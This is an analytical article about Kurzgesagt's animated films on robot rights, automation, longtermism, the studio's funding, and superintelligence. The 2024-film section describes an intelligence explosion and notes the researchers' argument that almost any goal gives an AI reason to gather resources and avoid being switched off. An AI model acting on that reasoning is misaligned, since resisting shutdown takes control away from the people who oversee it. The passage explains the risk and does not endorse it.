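# Philipp Dettmer and Kurzgesagt's animated videos on superintelligence and AI

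## Dettmer, the studio and the two AI videos of 2017

Kurzgesagt – In a Nutshell is an animation studio in Munich, best known for its YouTube channel, which explains science, technology and philosophy in short films with flat, simple drawings. The German name means "in short". Philipp Dettmer founded the studio in July 2013 and owns it. In December 2026 the English channel had 25.8 million subscribers and 4.04 billion views. Many of the films also exist in German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean.

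The studio has occasionally covered AI since 2017, when it released one film about whether conscious machines would deserve rights and another about automation and jobs. In 2024 it released a film on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Since 2025 it has also spoken out against "AI slop", low-quality media mass-produced with generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns in its training data).

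### Dettmer and the studio

Dettmer did not come to this work as a scientist. According to Hodder's *Philipp Dettmer*, a short biography from the publisher, he dropped out of high school at fifteen, met a teacher who gave him a passion for learning, and went on to study history and information design with a focus on infographics. His own website, in *About Philipp*, puts dates to the story: birth in Munich in January 1986, out of school in 2002, a school degree in 2006 with that teacher's help, and a degree in communications design from Munich University of Applied Sciences in 2013. (The two accounts don't quite fit, since he turned sixteen in January 2002, but nothing hangs on it.)

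Offspring Podcast's *Kurzgesagt and Visual Science ft. Philipp Dettmer*, an interview by two hosts from the Max Planck Society's network of doctoral researchers, traces the channel to an animated explainer that Dettmer made for his bachelor's thesis. The first video, on evolution, went up on 12 July 2013. Steve Taylor narrated it and still narrates the English films.

For a while the videos were a sideline that advertised a small design office and brought it business. The office's clients included Dell and Adidas. When Dettmer was 29, the Swiss research magazine Horizons profiled him in *The explainer Philipp Dettmer*. The channel then drew five million views a month, but Dettmer said the team could never live off it. He wrote the scripts himself. "There are no scientists in our team," he told the magazine, though by then he could call on a network of outside experts. He said he had picked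 science out of sheer interest.

The studio had 12 full-time staff by June 2017. It had more than 40 around November 2021, when Dettmer published *Immune*, his book about the immune system, and almost 70 by October 2025, plus freelancers. Peter Berger is now chief executive, and Dettmer keeps the title of founder and managing director.

In *A little about us*, Kurzgesagt says it aims to encourage "a science-based, humanist and optimistic worldview" and thinks a utopian future is possible. Dettmer's personal outlook has a darker starting point. In October 2024 he talked to Dani Di Placido of Forbes about "optimistic nihilism", the view that a universe with no purpose of its own leaves people free to choose theirs. Kurzgesagt released a film with that title in 2017.

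Kurzgesagt's *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, a film from October 2025, gives the fullest description of how the studio writes a script. Basic research leads to a draft. Two or three people then check the draft in depth, looking for first-hand sources and preferably scientific papers, and between one and three outside experts comment on it. Checking facts and compiling sources takes around 100 hours per video. The studio publishes a sources page that lists the references claim by claim. This is the studio's own account, and the film ends with an appeal to buy its calendar. Outsiders can read the sources page, but they have no similar way to check the hours or learn what the experts objected to and whether the writers listened.

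It is also an account of 2025. The sources for the earlier films are less well documented. The video description for *The Rise of the Machines*, Kurzgesagt's 2017 film on jobs, names two books and links to one study. In 2019 the studio conceded that it had not always had experts check its arguments.

### Whether a toaster could have rights

Kurzgesagt released the first of the two AI videos, *Do Robots Deserve Rights?*, in February 2017. It runs for about six minutes and begins with a toaster that anticipates what toast its owner wants, searches the internet for new kinds and likes to chat about progress in toast technology. The narrator asks at what level the toaster would become a person and whether unplugging it would be murder. He concludes that most likely no machine in 2017 deserves rights yet, and that people are not ready for one that does.

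The argument starts with consciousness, because most claims to human or animal rights are based on it, though nobody knows what it is. Some neuroscientists believe that any sufficiently advanced system can generate consciousness, in which case a toaster with powerful enough hardware might become self-aware. On the studio's view, self-awareness alone would still not give the toaster rights. Consciousness matters because it makes suffering possible, and suffering means feeling pain and being aware of it. A being that feels no pain or pleasure has no preferences for rights to protect. Human rights follow from traits that evolved in human brains, such as a sense of fairness and the dislike of pain that keeps people out of fires. A toaster that cannot move would not mind being caged, and without a fear of death it would not mind being taken apart.

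The narrator says robots probably won't suffer unless people program them to. The writers then imagine two ways this might happen. Engineers might build in pain and emotions on purpose, or machines might do so themselves. Many technologists expect an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised rapid rise in ability when an AI improves itself and each improvement speeds up the next. People would then have little say in how robots work, and an AI might find pain useful for the same reason it was useful in evolution. The narrator asks whether such robots would deserve rights but doesn't answer.

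This is the weakest part of the film. The writers allow that consciousness might simply emerge once a system is complex enough, yet they assume, without explaining the difference, that somebody would have to add suffering deliberately. That assumption is less plausible now that engineers train language models on data and the models develop abilities nobody specifically decided to add. If suffering is possible in machines at all, it could presumably emerge the same way. The film also moves too quickly, in a single sentence, from "no pain or pleasure" to "no preference". A chess program ranks its moves without feeling anything, and philosophers argue at length about whether a ranking of that kind could ever matter morally.

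The second half is stronger and concerns people more than machines. The narrator suggests that humans should perhaps worry less about the danger from superintelligent robots and more about "the danger we pose to them". René Descartes argued that animals were mere automata, which made injuring a rabbit about as wrong as punching a stuffed toy. People who committed great crimes have described their victims as closer to animals than to civilised humans. An owner who could force a sentient AI to work, possibly by "programmed torture", could make a lot of money, and so would have a strong reason to deny that it felt anything. The narrator points to slave owners who claimed that slavery benefited the slaves, men who thought women were better off without the hard decisions that come with a vote, and farmers who say that care and feeding justify an animal's early death.

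This argument about motives is a good reason to distrust an owner's assurance that a machine feels nothing, but it doesn't show that any machine does feel something. Owners can also have the opposite incentive, since a company selling a companion chatbot may profit when customers believe it has feelings.

The video leaves open how anyone could detect consciousness in a machine, whether programmed pain would be real pain, and which rights a robot would want. The writers also don't consider the obvious precaution of forbidding people to build a machine that can suffer. More recent discussion is conditional in much the same way. One philosopher in Particle, an Australian science magazine, holds that robots should "certainly" have rights once they are conscious and can suffer or enjoy their lives. Another points out that people count every human as a person, even one who lacks the usual mental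 traits, which is a difficulty for any theory that ties rights to mental capacities alone.

ScienceAlert reported in February 2017 that the film had passed a million views in less than a day. The site called it essential viewing for anyone interested in AI and noted that an Oxford mathematician had argued the year before for protecting AI under human rights.

### Why automation was supposed to be different this time

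Four months later the studio followed with *The Rise of the Machines*, about what machines might do to people's jobs. In LingQ's transcript, the narrator opens by asking how long it will be before machines do the viewer's job better than the viewer does. The team spent about 900 hours on the video over more than nine months. Its two source books were *Rise of the Robots* by Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur who expects automation to leave too few jobs, and *The Second Machine Age* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

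The writers first describe how inventions used to affect jobs. An invention made work more productive and destroyed some old jobs, but it created new and often better ones, and people moved from farms to factories and then to services. The industries of the information age, however, grow without hiring many people. Cars once put millions of people to work, directly or through the roads and cities built around them. According to the studio, the internet has not created enough jobs to make up for the industries it is killing.

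Machine learning adds to this. A complicated job can be broken down into "many narrowly defined and predictable tasks one after another", and a machine can learn those tasks from data one at a time. Software also costs nothing to copy. The film's example is a San Francisco company whose program manages projects for large corporations. The program identifies which parts of a project a machine can do, hires freelancers online for the rest, and records how they do it, so the freelancers are in effect training their replacement. Costs fall by about 50% in the first year and by another 25% in the second. The narrator concludes that people who do complex work on a computer may lose their jobs sooner than the remaining factory workers, an idea that was less familiar in 2017 than it is now.

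Much of the film's force comes from pairs of companies. At its peak in 2004 the video rental chain Blockbuster had 84,000 employees and $6 billion in revenue; in 2016 Netflix had 4,500 employees and $9 billion. The division is easy to do:

- Blockbuster: $6,000,000,000 ÷ 84,000 ≈ $71,000 per employee
- Netflix: $9,000,000,000 ÷ 4,500 = $2,000,000 per employee

Netflix took in about 28 times as much per employee. Adjusting for inflation would raise Blockbuster's figure to roughly $90,000, which would barely change the comparison.

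For the other pair, the narrator says that General Motors "made" about $11 billion in 1979 with more than 800,000 workers, and Google about $14 billion in 2012 with 58,000. These sums are profits, so they can't be compared with the Netflix figures, which are revenue. The comparison matches a passage from Ford's book in Goodreads' *Rise of the Robots Quotes*, where Google has fewer than 38,000 people. *The Rise of the Robots* (2015), a blogger's report of a talk by Ford, gives the same 38,000 and adds that the General Motors figure is adjusted for inflation. The film's figure of 58,000 weakens the studio's case, wherever it came from. With Ford's numbers, Google earned about $368,000 per employee and General Motors $13,000, which by coincidence is again a factor of 28.

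After the companies, the writers turn to the economy as a whole. Americans worked 194 billion hours in both 1998 and 2013, although output rose by 42% and the population by more than 40 million. The narrator concludes that "productivity is separating from human labor."

These figures are real. Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog, quotes them from an article by Shawn Sprague of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But they cover only the business sector, which leaves out government, and the choice of years matters. The economy was in the middle of a boom in 1998, while in 2013 it was still recovering from the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, which Sprague's article uses as its case study. A 42% rise in output from the same hours works out at about 2.4% a year, not far from the American average since the Second World War. If machines had begun to replace people at an unprecedented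 rate, productivity should have grown much faster than usual. A decade of weak demand explains the flat hours at least as well as automation does.

### The economists' reply

A more basic problem with the company pairs is that the number of people one firm employs doesn't show how many people work overall. Netflix also pays studios, film crews and data centres, whose workers aren't counted among its 4,500 employees. Customers who spend less on renting films spend the difference elsewhere, and somebody has to supply what they buy.

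The inference rests on what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. *The economic effects of automation aren't what you think they are* (2019), a blog post, applies this idea to the same picture of jobs that the studio uses. A job is indeed a bundle of tasks, and the occupational database O*NET lists around 20,000 tasks. When one is automated, the economy does not end up with one task fewer, because employers rebundle the others and new tasks appear, including looking after the machines. One commenter on the Kurzgesagt film similarly wrote that automation "only changes jobs". In Marginal Revolution University's *Cowen/Tabarrok*, a debate between two economists, Alex Tabarrok argues that the gains from new technology, including new varieties of jobs, will continue to outpace the losses.

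This reply refutes the inference from Netflix, but it does not prove that new tasks will always suit humans better than machines. The studio was disputing that assumption when it said that many people would have "no further room to specialize". In a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind describes automation as a contest between a force that substitutes for workers and a force that complements them. He thinks the Luddites were wrong because they worried too much about the substituting force, but he twice qualifies this verdict with the words "until now". Past experience counts against the film's forecast, but the film's whole claim is that past experience no longer applies, and only the later numbers can settle whether it does.

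### The forecast and the labour market of 2026

At the start, the narrator quotes a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, which estimated that almost half of American jobs could be automated within about two decades, by about 2033. The estimate concerned what machines might become able to do, not how many people would be laid off.

Mass unemployment has not come, though the period is well over halfway through. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US rate was 4.0% in November 2026. That figure makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when analysts had expected them to add 90,000, and the rate fell because people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. Economists disagreed about what the report meant, and one called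 it "awesomely strong".

The most useful count for AI comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists found 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country that by the film's estimate needs up to 150,000 new jobs a month to keep pace with its population. The count leaves out jobs that disappear when companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, because companies don't announce these. Goldman's model, which is meant to capture the net effect, put the drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The count may also be too high. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, notes that the bank has not shown how it gets the number, and Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing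 Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts that AI alone explains the cuts. Monthly figures vary widely. A separate tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

The studio predicted rather well which jobs AI would hurt. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs, nearly all of it work done at a computer, and young workers are affected most. Faisal cites a Stanford study from August 2026 in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Factories, meanwhile, added 13,000 jobs in November, helped by investment in AI. The studio also claimed that the new industries would employ hardly anyone, which has so far proved wrong in a way its writers could not easily have foreseen. Lichtenberg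 reports that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, more than all the layoffs Goldman counted, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, quotes Goldman's economists as saying that a wave of AI layoffs has yet to appear and that displacement will matter more after 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank had estimated in October that AI could displace one worker in eleven. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so on that view the next recession will be the real test of the film's forecast.

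## Trust, funding and the long-term future, 2019 to 2023

On 3 March 2019, in a film called *Can You Trust Kurzgesagt Videos?*, Kurzgesagt acknowledged unchecked early work and withdrew two films from 2015, one about addiction and one about the European refugee crisis. Both were among its most successful. Clearer Thinking (2019), a website that teaches critical thinking, put their combined views at 31 million and praised the studio for admitting mistakes in films that still attracted viewers.

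The team had written the refugee script in one Sunday afternoon and animated it within a week. The narrator still thinks European countries were right to help, but he says the film insulted people and dismissed real concerns. The team had based the addiction film on one source. They presented the idea that addiction is purely psychological and depends on a person's circumstances as the truth, without asking any scientists about the research behind it. Some specialists hold that view, but many reject it.

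Deleting a film isn't obviously the best way to correct it. In the kottke.org post *Regarding the Thoughtful Cultivation of the Archived Internet*, the blogger welcomed Kurzgesagt's decision to delete its films but was unsure whether to delete his own bad old posts, leave them up with a note, or rewrite them. Kurzgesagt took the films off its channel but told viewers they were free to upload them elsewhere, so the mistakes remained on record.

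### Coffee Break's complaint

Nine days later the YouTuber Coffee Break published a reply, "Trust – In a Nutshell". Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, covers the dispute in its entry *Kurzgesagt* (2018). Coffee Break had emailed Dettmer questions about the addiction film for a series of his own. He complained that Dettmer had then released a film about the same failings first.

Dettmer answered questions on Reddit the same day. He introduced himself as "the person responsible for every mistake we make" and agreed to let Coffee Break publish all their emails. The emails showed that Dettmer had cooperated, though warily, and that Coffee Break had never answered his last message. Coffee Break said he had been busy and hadn't known there was any hurry. Some readers also noticed that the emails had a gap of almost two weeks in February and that Dettmer had offered an interview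 only days before his own film came out. Dettmer also said on Reddit that Johann Hari, the journalist whose book was the film's only source, had written most of the script.

It's impossible to tell from the emails why Dettmer acted when he did. The narrator says the team had been discussing the two films for a long time, which may well be true. But he doesn't mention that another YouTuber was asking about one of them, which he should have done in a film about trust.

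The narrator also promised that "different experts" approve every video. The phrase doesn't identify the experts, and this mattered more once the studio took up a contested question in moral philosophy.

### How many people are still to come

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who see improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human*, subtitled *A Glimpse Into The Far Future* and released on 28 June 2022, introduces longtermism without using the word.

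The writers start with the past. About 117 billion people have been born in 200,000 years and 109 billion of them have died, so roughly 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. Our World in Data uses the same numbers, which come from the same two demographers. For the future, the writers multiply a number of years by a constant 125 million births a year, the rate that the UN projects for about 2100. They assume that humans will last as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and have used up 200,000 of them:

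- 800,000 years × 125,000,000 births per year = 100,000,000,000,000 people

That is 100 trillion people, about 850 times as many as have lived so far. If humans survive for ten million years, as the most durable mammals do, the estimate rises to 1.2 quadrillion people still to come. If their descendants settle 100 billion stars for 10 billion years, with 100 million births a year around each star, it rises to 10²⁹.

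The film's largest number, a tredecillion (10⁴²), is miscalculated. The narrator says it comes from dividing a galaxy's energy by one person's needs. On its sources page, Kurzgesagt instead divides an estimate of the living matter a galaxy could support, 10⁴⁸ kilogram-years, by 10,000 kilograms and a life of 100 years. But the 10,000 is a ratio, the weight of all the living things that feed and supply a person divided by that person's own weight, so Kurzgesagt should have multiplied it by the person's weight. For someone of 60 kilograms, the answer is 60 times smaller, but this doesn't affect the film's argument.

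The constant birth rate matters much more. The narrator asks viewers to take the estimates with "a gigantic grain of salt" and admits that a stable rate is unlikely. On the sources page, women have just under two children on average in 2100, which is too few to keep a population level. If that continued, births would shrink by something like a quarter of a percent a year, and the sum of all future births would be:

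- 125,000,000 ÷ 0.0025 = 50,000,000,000 people

Fifty billion is fewer than half the people who have already lived. Nobody knows what birth rates will be thousands of years from now, and they may well rise again. Still, the writers' figure of 100 trillion, which they call conservative, could be 2,000 times too high even without a catastrophe.

The narrator argues from these numbers that the unborn are "by far the largest group of people – and the most disenfranchised", and that they depend on people today for their existence. He says viewers should see themselves as living near the start of human history and take more care with the present because of it, but he doesn't ask them to do anything specific.

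The dangers he mentions are asteroids, nuclear weapons, diseases that cross the globe in days, and the changes industry has made to the atmosphere. He doesn't mention AI, although the studio had discussed superintelligent machines in 2017 and many longtermists consider AI the greatest risk. On the day of the release, Lizka (2022) opened a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Kurzgesagt*, in which a commenter called AI "the elephant in the room". The thread also contains a guess that AI was left out because it might have spoiled the optimistic mood.

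### Whether possible people count

The main objection to this kind of argument is that possible people may not matter as much as living ones. Somebody who is never born can't miss anything, so it is hard to say who suffers if the 100 trillion are never born. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, which holds that an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody.

*Longtermism*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity in the effective altruism movement, answers with examples. One, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that leaving broken glass in the woods is wrong even if the child who will step on it has not been born yet. Parents also plan for children they have not conceived, and governments plan for future generations.

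These cases show that hurting someone is no less bad because the victim is born later, but in each of them the child or the generation arrives anyway, so they don't show that failing to create a person harms anyone. The narrator treats the two ideas as one when he warns that many people "may never come to exist" and, in the next sentence, puts quadrillions of them "at our mercy". To argue from the broken glass to the 100 trillion, a longtermist has to add that a good life is worth creating for its own sake. That claim also seems to give people a reason to have as many happy children as possible, and many who find it plausible at first change their minds when they notice this.

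The disagreement makes no difference to some decisions. Extinction this century would kill about eight billion living people, which is reason enough to guard against nuclear war and pandemics. The 100 trillion possible future people start to matter when money is short and somebody has to choose between slightly reducing the risk of extinction and, say, treating malaria now. One criticism listed in a post on the same forum was that *The Last Human* and a later film about the collapse of civilisation emphasise hypothetical people so much that they distract from present suffering.

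The film never raises the objection, perhaps partly because of the experts the studio chose. Of the three it thanks, Toby Newberry and Anders Sandberg were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and Korbinian Rüger was a philosopher at LMU Munich. The studio also sent viewers to 80,000 Hours for the moral implications. Reviewers like these can catch errors in the theory but are less likely to ask whether the film should present it without opposing views.

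### What Open Philanthropy paid for

At the end of *The Last Human*, the narrator announces channels in six more languages and thanks Open Philanthropy for supporting them. "Their values align with ours in many fundamental ways", he says, and promises more joint projects. Open Philanthropy was a grantmaker linked to effective altruism and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

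Open Philanthropy made three contracts with Kurzgesagt. The first, in December 2021, was worth €2,413,800 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*, it paid for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future, and for translations of existing films. The second, in March 2022, was worth €2,658,344. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content*, it paid for short videos for platforms like TikTok and YouTube Shorts, some of them on the same subjects. The third, in 2023, was worth €1,600,000 and paid for more videos on effective altruism and the long-run future, as part of Open Philanthropy's effort to enlarge the community of people working against global catastrophic risks.

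- €2,413,800 + €2,658,344 + €1,600,000 = €6,672,144

The euro amounts are safer to quote, because Open Philanthropy has given two dollar figures for the first contract, $2,649,936 and $2,855,224. A widely repeated figure of €2.97 million for March 2022 is the dollar amount mislabeled as euros. The studio has said this money was for translations and TikTok videos, which combines the purposes of the first two contracts.

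The three contracts total at least $7.3 million. The Gates Foundation, which had commissioned a film about the end of disease, gave the studio $570,000 in 2015, about a thirteenth as much.

### The accusation of December 2022

In December 2022 a YouTuber who posts as thehatedone released a video accusing the studio of having been "basically bought off by billionaires". The YouTuber also called the channel a "major tool for propaganda" and estimated that it had received $7 million from billionaires' funds and, over its entire history, $3.5 million from supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon. The complaint had little to do with AI, and the sources listed with it deal mostly with Bill Gates, the measurement of poverty and carbon removal.

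The first estimate was a little high. Open Philanthropy's first two contracts and the Gates grant of 2015 add up to between $6.2 million and $6.4 million. The comparison with Patreon is less fair, because viewers also spend money in the studio's shop.

The studio replied on Reddit on 23 January 2023. It said that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers, through the shop, Patreon and Google's advertising payments, and 24% from sponsorships and grants. The source of the other 11% is unclear. The studio added that its own staff do all the research and that every contract it has signed rules out editorial influence.

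The percentages are compatible with the contracts. By then Open Philanthropy had promised €5.07 million. If the studio had received all of it by the end of 2022, and no other sponsor had contributed to the 24%, its income over the three years would have been about €21 million. Other sponsors did contribute, so either the studio earned more than that or some of the money came later. Neither would be surprising for a company with several dozen employees.

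However, a three-year average is a flattering way to present this money. Open Philanthropy made its first contract in the last month of the second year, so its share of the studio's income in 2022 alone was presumably much higher. Counting advertising as income from viewers is also generous, because advertisers pay it, though only if people watch.

### Scripts, topics and shared views

Whether Kurzgesagt was "bought" depends on whether the word means that funders dictate the scripts, that their money affects which topics the studio picks, or only that they pay people who already agreed with them.

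Little evidence suggests that funders dictate scripts. The studio says its contracts include the no-influence clause, but Open Philanthropy doesn't mention it when describing them. *The Last Human* doesn't mention AI, which is stronger evidence that the studio controls its scripts. Open Philanthropy had a programme on risks from advanced AI, and a funder that controlled the script would probably have asked for a sentence about them. But such a funder might also have preferred a cheerful first film, so this is suggestive at most.

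Funding almost certainly affects the choice of topics. Open Philanthropy stated in writing that it hired the studio as a contractor to make videos on subjects it named, rather than giving it a general donation. Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the public description of the first contract before it went online. Open Philanthropy also paid for similar work elsewhere, including $50,000 worth of French videos about longtermism from Gaëtan Selle.

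Other sponsors have had the same opportunity. In *Let's create together!*, Kurzgesagt invites organisations that want to "raise awareness for a certain topic" to cover the production costs of a video, and says it loves to work with "like-minded people". It gives *The Last Human* as an example, and reports a new Gates Foundation grant in 2025 for "independently produced videos". Erasmus University Rotterdam's *TRESCA project collaborates with YouTube channel that’s lying to 17 million people* describes the studio's work with TRESCA, an EU-funded project to build trust in science through better communication. The collaboration produced a film in December 2021 about the difficulties of communicating science.

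A clause against editorial influence doesn't stop sponsors from affecting which subjects the studio covers, since the two can agree on a subject before anyone writes a script. Even if every film were accurate, the selection would still lean towards what sponsors care about.

The studio and Open Philanthropy also shared much of their outlook before the funding. Kurzgesagt gives its mission as making science and humanism appealing to as many people as possible, and its 2017 film on robot rights already dealt with an intelligence explosion. Mell-Taylor (2021), in *The Inescapable Neoliberal Bias Behind ‘Kurzgesagt — In a Nutshell'*, attacked the channel's philosophy on 23 December 2021, the month of the first contract and half a year before *The Last Human*. This was too early for Open Philanthropy's money to have caused the bias Mell-Taylor described.

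But this defence is weaker than it sounds, because a funder that picks people who already agree with it has no need to interfere. It can pay for them to say more of what they believe and to say it in six more languages.

One commenter in Lizka's thread suggested that effective altruists take jobs at the studio and "steer them to create even more EA-aligned content". Nothing connects this suggestion to the funder. According to the thread, when Kurzgesagt's *The Last Human* (2022) had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people, or 0.07%, had clicked through to the article at 80,000 Hours, and 85 of them had subscribed to the charity's newsletter. The film has since drawn at least 13.9 million views. Clicks are a poor measure of its influence, though, because a viewer can take in the idea that the unborn outnumber everyone else without following a link.

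## The 2024 video on superintelligence

Kurzgesagt released *A.I. ‐ Humanity's Final Invention?* on 6 August 2024, two years after *The Last Human*. The video runs for almost 17 minutes and covers the danger that the earlier film left out. It argues that humans control the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals, so they could lose control of it to machines that are more intelligent than they are.

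### From flatworms to ChatGPT

The narrator defines intelligence as the ability to learn, think, and solve problems with what one has learned. Brains use a lot of energy, so most animals evolved only enough intelligence for a narrow range of tasks. The earliest brains appeared in flatworms 500 million years ago. Hominins, the group that includes humans, emerged seven million years ago, and their intelligence slowly turned "from a screwdriver to a multi-tool". Once people could build on what earlier generations had learned, they no longer had to wait for evolution.

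The writers compare the development of AI to the evolution of animal intelligence. They liken a chatbot and a chemistry program from the mid-1960s to flatworms. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 is "maybe a bee", superb at one task and useless at everything else. In 2016 an AI beat the best human players at Go, and another soon learned chess in four hours by playing against itself. ChatGPT was a bigger step because it did well on many different tests.

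The ladder makes the story easy to follow, but it is a doubtful theory of intelligence. Kurzgesagt's sources page for the film cites a review by Juliane Bräuer and colleagues, who argue that there is no single "cognition" that some animals have more of than others. Dogs are outstanding at reading human gestures but ordinary at physical puzzles. New Caledonian crows make tools but do no better than related birds on many other physical tasks. If nobody can rank a dog and a crow on one scale, it is hard to say when a machine is "as intelligent as even an average human". The machine may be far better than people at some things and still worse at others.

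The film makes a more serious mistake when it explains neural networks, which are large networks of artificial neurons that start out bad at their tasks. The narrator says machine learning lets algorithms "write their own code and improve themselves". A training procedure designed by people actually adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers get better. The network writes no code and doesn't choose what to change. The film later presents self-improvement as the step that could change everything, so a viewer who believed the earlier line would think machines had already taken that step. The narrator is right that researchers don't know exactly what happens inside a trained network, which he calls "a capable black box of code".

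### A million copies

The rest of the film depends on the difference between narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task and can't carry that skill to others, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn and do any mental task that people can. The narrator admits that nobody knows how to build an AGI, but says that faster computers and more money will produce more powerful AI. For this claim, the studio cites a 2018 article from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. OpenAI was slightly more careful, noting that a lot of computing power sometimes "just exposes the shortcomings of our current algorithms".

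An AGI no smarter than an average person would already disrupt civilisation, according to the narrator, because it is software. He asks viewers to compare the world's 8 million scientists with a million copies of an AGI that work around the clock and think ten times faster than humans. He doesn't do the sum, but a week has 168 hours and a scientist might work 40 of them:

- 1,000,000 copies × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 42,000,000 full-time researchers

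UNESCO counted 8.854 million full-time researchers in 2018, so the copies would do nearly five times as much work as all of them together.

The factor of ten is the weakest number in this argument. The narrator says ChatGPT already works at least ten times faster than skilled humans at the tasks it was made for, but Kurzgesagt gives no source for the speed. Thinking ten times faster also wouldn't make science ten times faster, because scientists have to grow cells, wait for patients to recover and queue for telescopes. A million copies of one program might also share the same blind spots.

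The studio adds a caveat of its own on the sources page, which the narrator leaves out: running AI is expensive. It cites an estimate from 2023 by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT cost $694,444 a day in computing hardware, spread over 3,617 servers. That is $192 per server per day. Suppose, as a rough guess, that every copy of the AGI needed a server to itself:

- 1,000,000 servers × $192 × 365 days ≈ $70 billion a year

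This is a large sum, but it comes to about $1,700 a year for each of the 42 million researchers, which is less than any scientist works for. On these assumptions, the cost wouldn't stop anybody who had such an AGI, but the supply of hardware might, because a million servers is 276 times the number estimated for ChatGPT.

The narrator then suggests that the copies could cure cancer, end the energy shortage or fix climate change, but that their owners could also have them guide drones in war or engineer a virus that kills only people with green eyes. He also asks whether whoever controlled an AGI would "own the economy". Here the studio cites the economist William Nordhaus, who describes a future in which workers are well paid but almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Nordhaus adds that this income would still reach ordinary people as long as they, or their governments, own the companies.

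### The intelligence explosion

Once an AGI is smart enough to do AI research, AI should progress much faster, and the improved AI would be better at research too. An AI might even learn to improve itself directly. This is the intelligence explosion that the studio mentioned in its 2017 film on robot rights. The narrator says it might take months, years or decades, and that "this is all speculative".

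The writers seem to have toned this part down. The script quoted on the sources page differs from the finished film and looks like an earlier draft. In it, AGI "could happen suddenly", and some researchers fear that self-improvement "may be inevitable". The writers cut both phrases and added the remark about speculation. In the draft, an AGI also makes itself more intelligent, while in the film it first speeds up AI research in general, which is the more plausible order.

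The process ends with a superintelligence, next to which humans might be "as laughably stupid" as squirrels are next to humans. It could be "a god in a box" that brings wealth and happiness, or it could end civilisation. Nobody knows what goals it would have. The narrator's only reason to expect the worst from the machine itself is that humans have not been kind to animals they consider less intelligent.

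That is a weak reason, because human motives come from evolution and an AI's would come from training. AI safety researchers usually argue instead that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so it needn't be cruel to be dangerous. The film doesn't include this argument. On the sources page, the studio answers the question about motives by outlining two theories of consciousness, although a machine needn't be conscious to pursue a goal.

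The narrator also says nothing about alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), safety tests, or what governments could do through regulation or treaties. He ends with the world's richest companies racing to build more powerful AI: "Whatever our future is, we are running towards it." This is an oddly passive ending for a studio that wants to encourage optimism, and a viewer could easily conclude that nothing can be done.

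### When researchers expect it

The narrator says "most AI researchers" think AGI will match humans "sometime this century, maybe already in a few years". The main source is a survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues of 289 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

This supports "this century" fairly well, with two reservations. Zhang's team defined human-level machine intelligence as machines "collectively" doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Many narrow programs together could meet that definition without any of them being an AGI. The team also asked when this would happen, and the answers don't show how suddenly it would come, so the writers were right to cut the line about suddenness just before this claim in the draft.

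In January 2024, seven months before the film, Katja Grace and colleagues published a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with answers from 2,778 researchers. The researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But when Grace's team asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116. The two questions are close to equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Researchers evidently don't have settled views on this, and a film that quotes them should probably mention that.

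The film's phrase "maybe already in a few years" has less support. The earliest date on the sources page is 2028, the lower extreme of an economic model whose average prediction is 2041. To its credit, the studio also cites a paper by the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, though the film doesn't mention him. Fjelland argues that AGI is impossible in principle because computers "are not in the world" as people are.

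### Whether AI remained narrow

The narrator calls ChatGPT "a major step up" but says its intelligence "remains narrow" and that it doesn't understand what it writes. Calling it narrow was already questionable in 2024. Less than a minute earlier, he had praised ChatGPT as far broader than any earlier system, and a program that can translate, summarise and help with maths doesn't fit the usual meaning of narrow.

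By late 2026 the label was wrong, because a model that can hold a conversation and also help develop its successor is not comparable to a screwdriver. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

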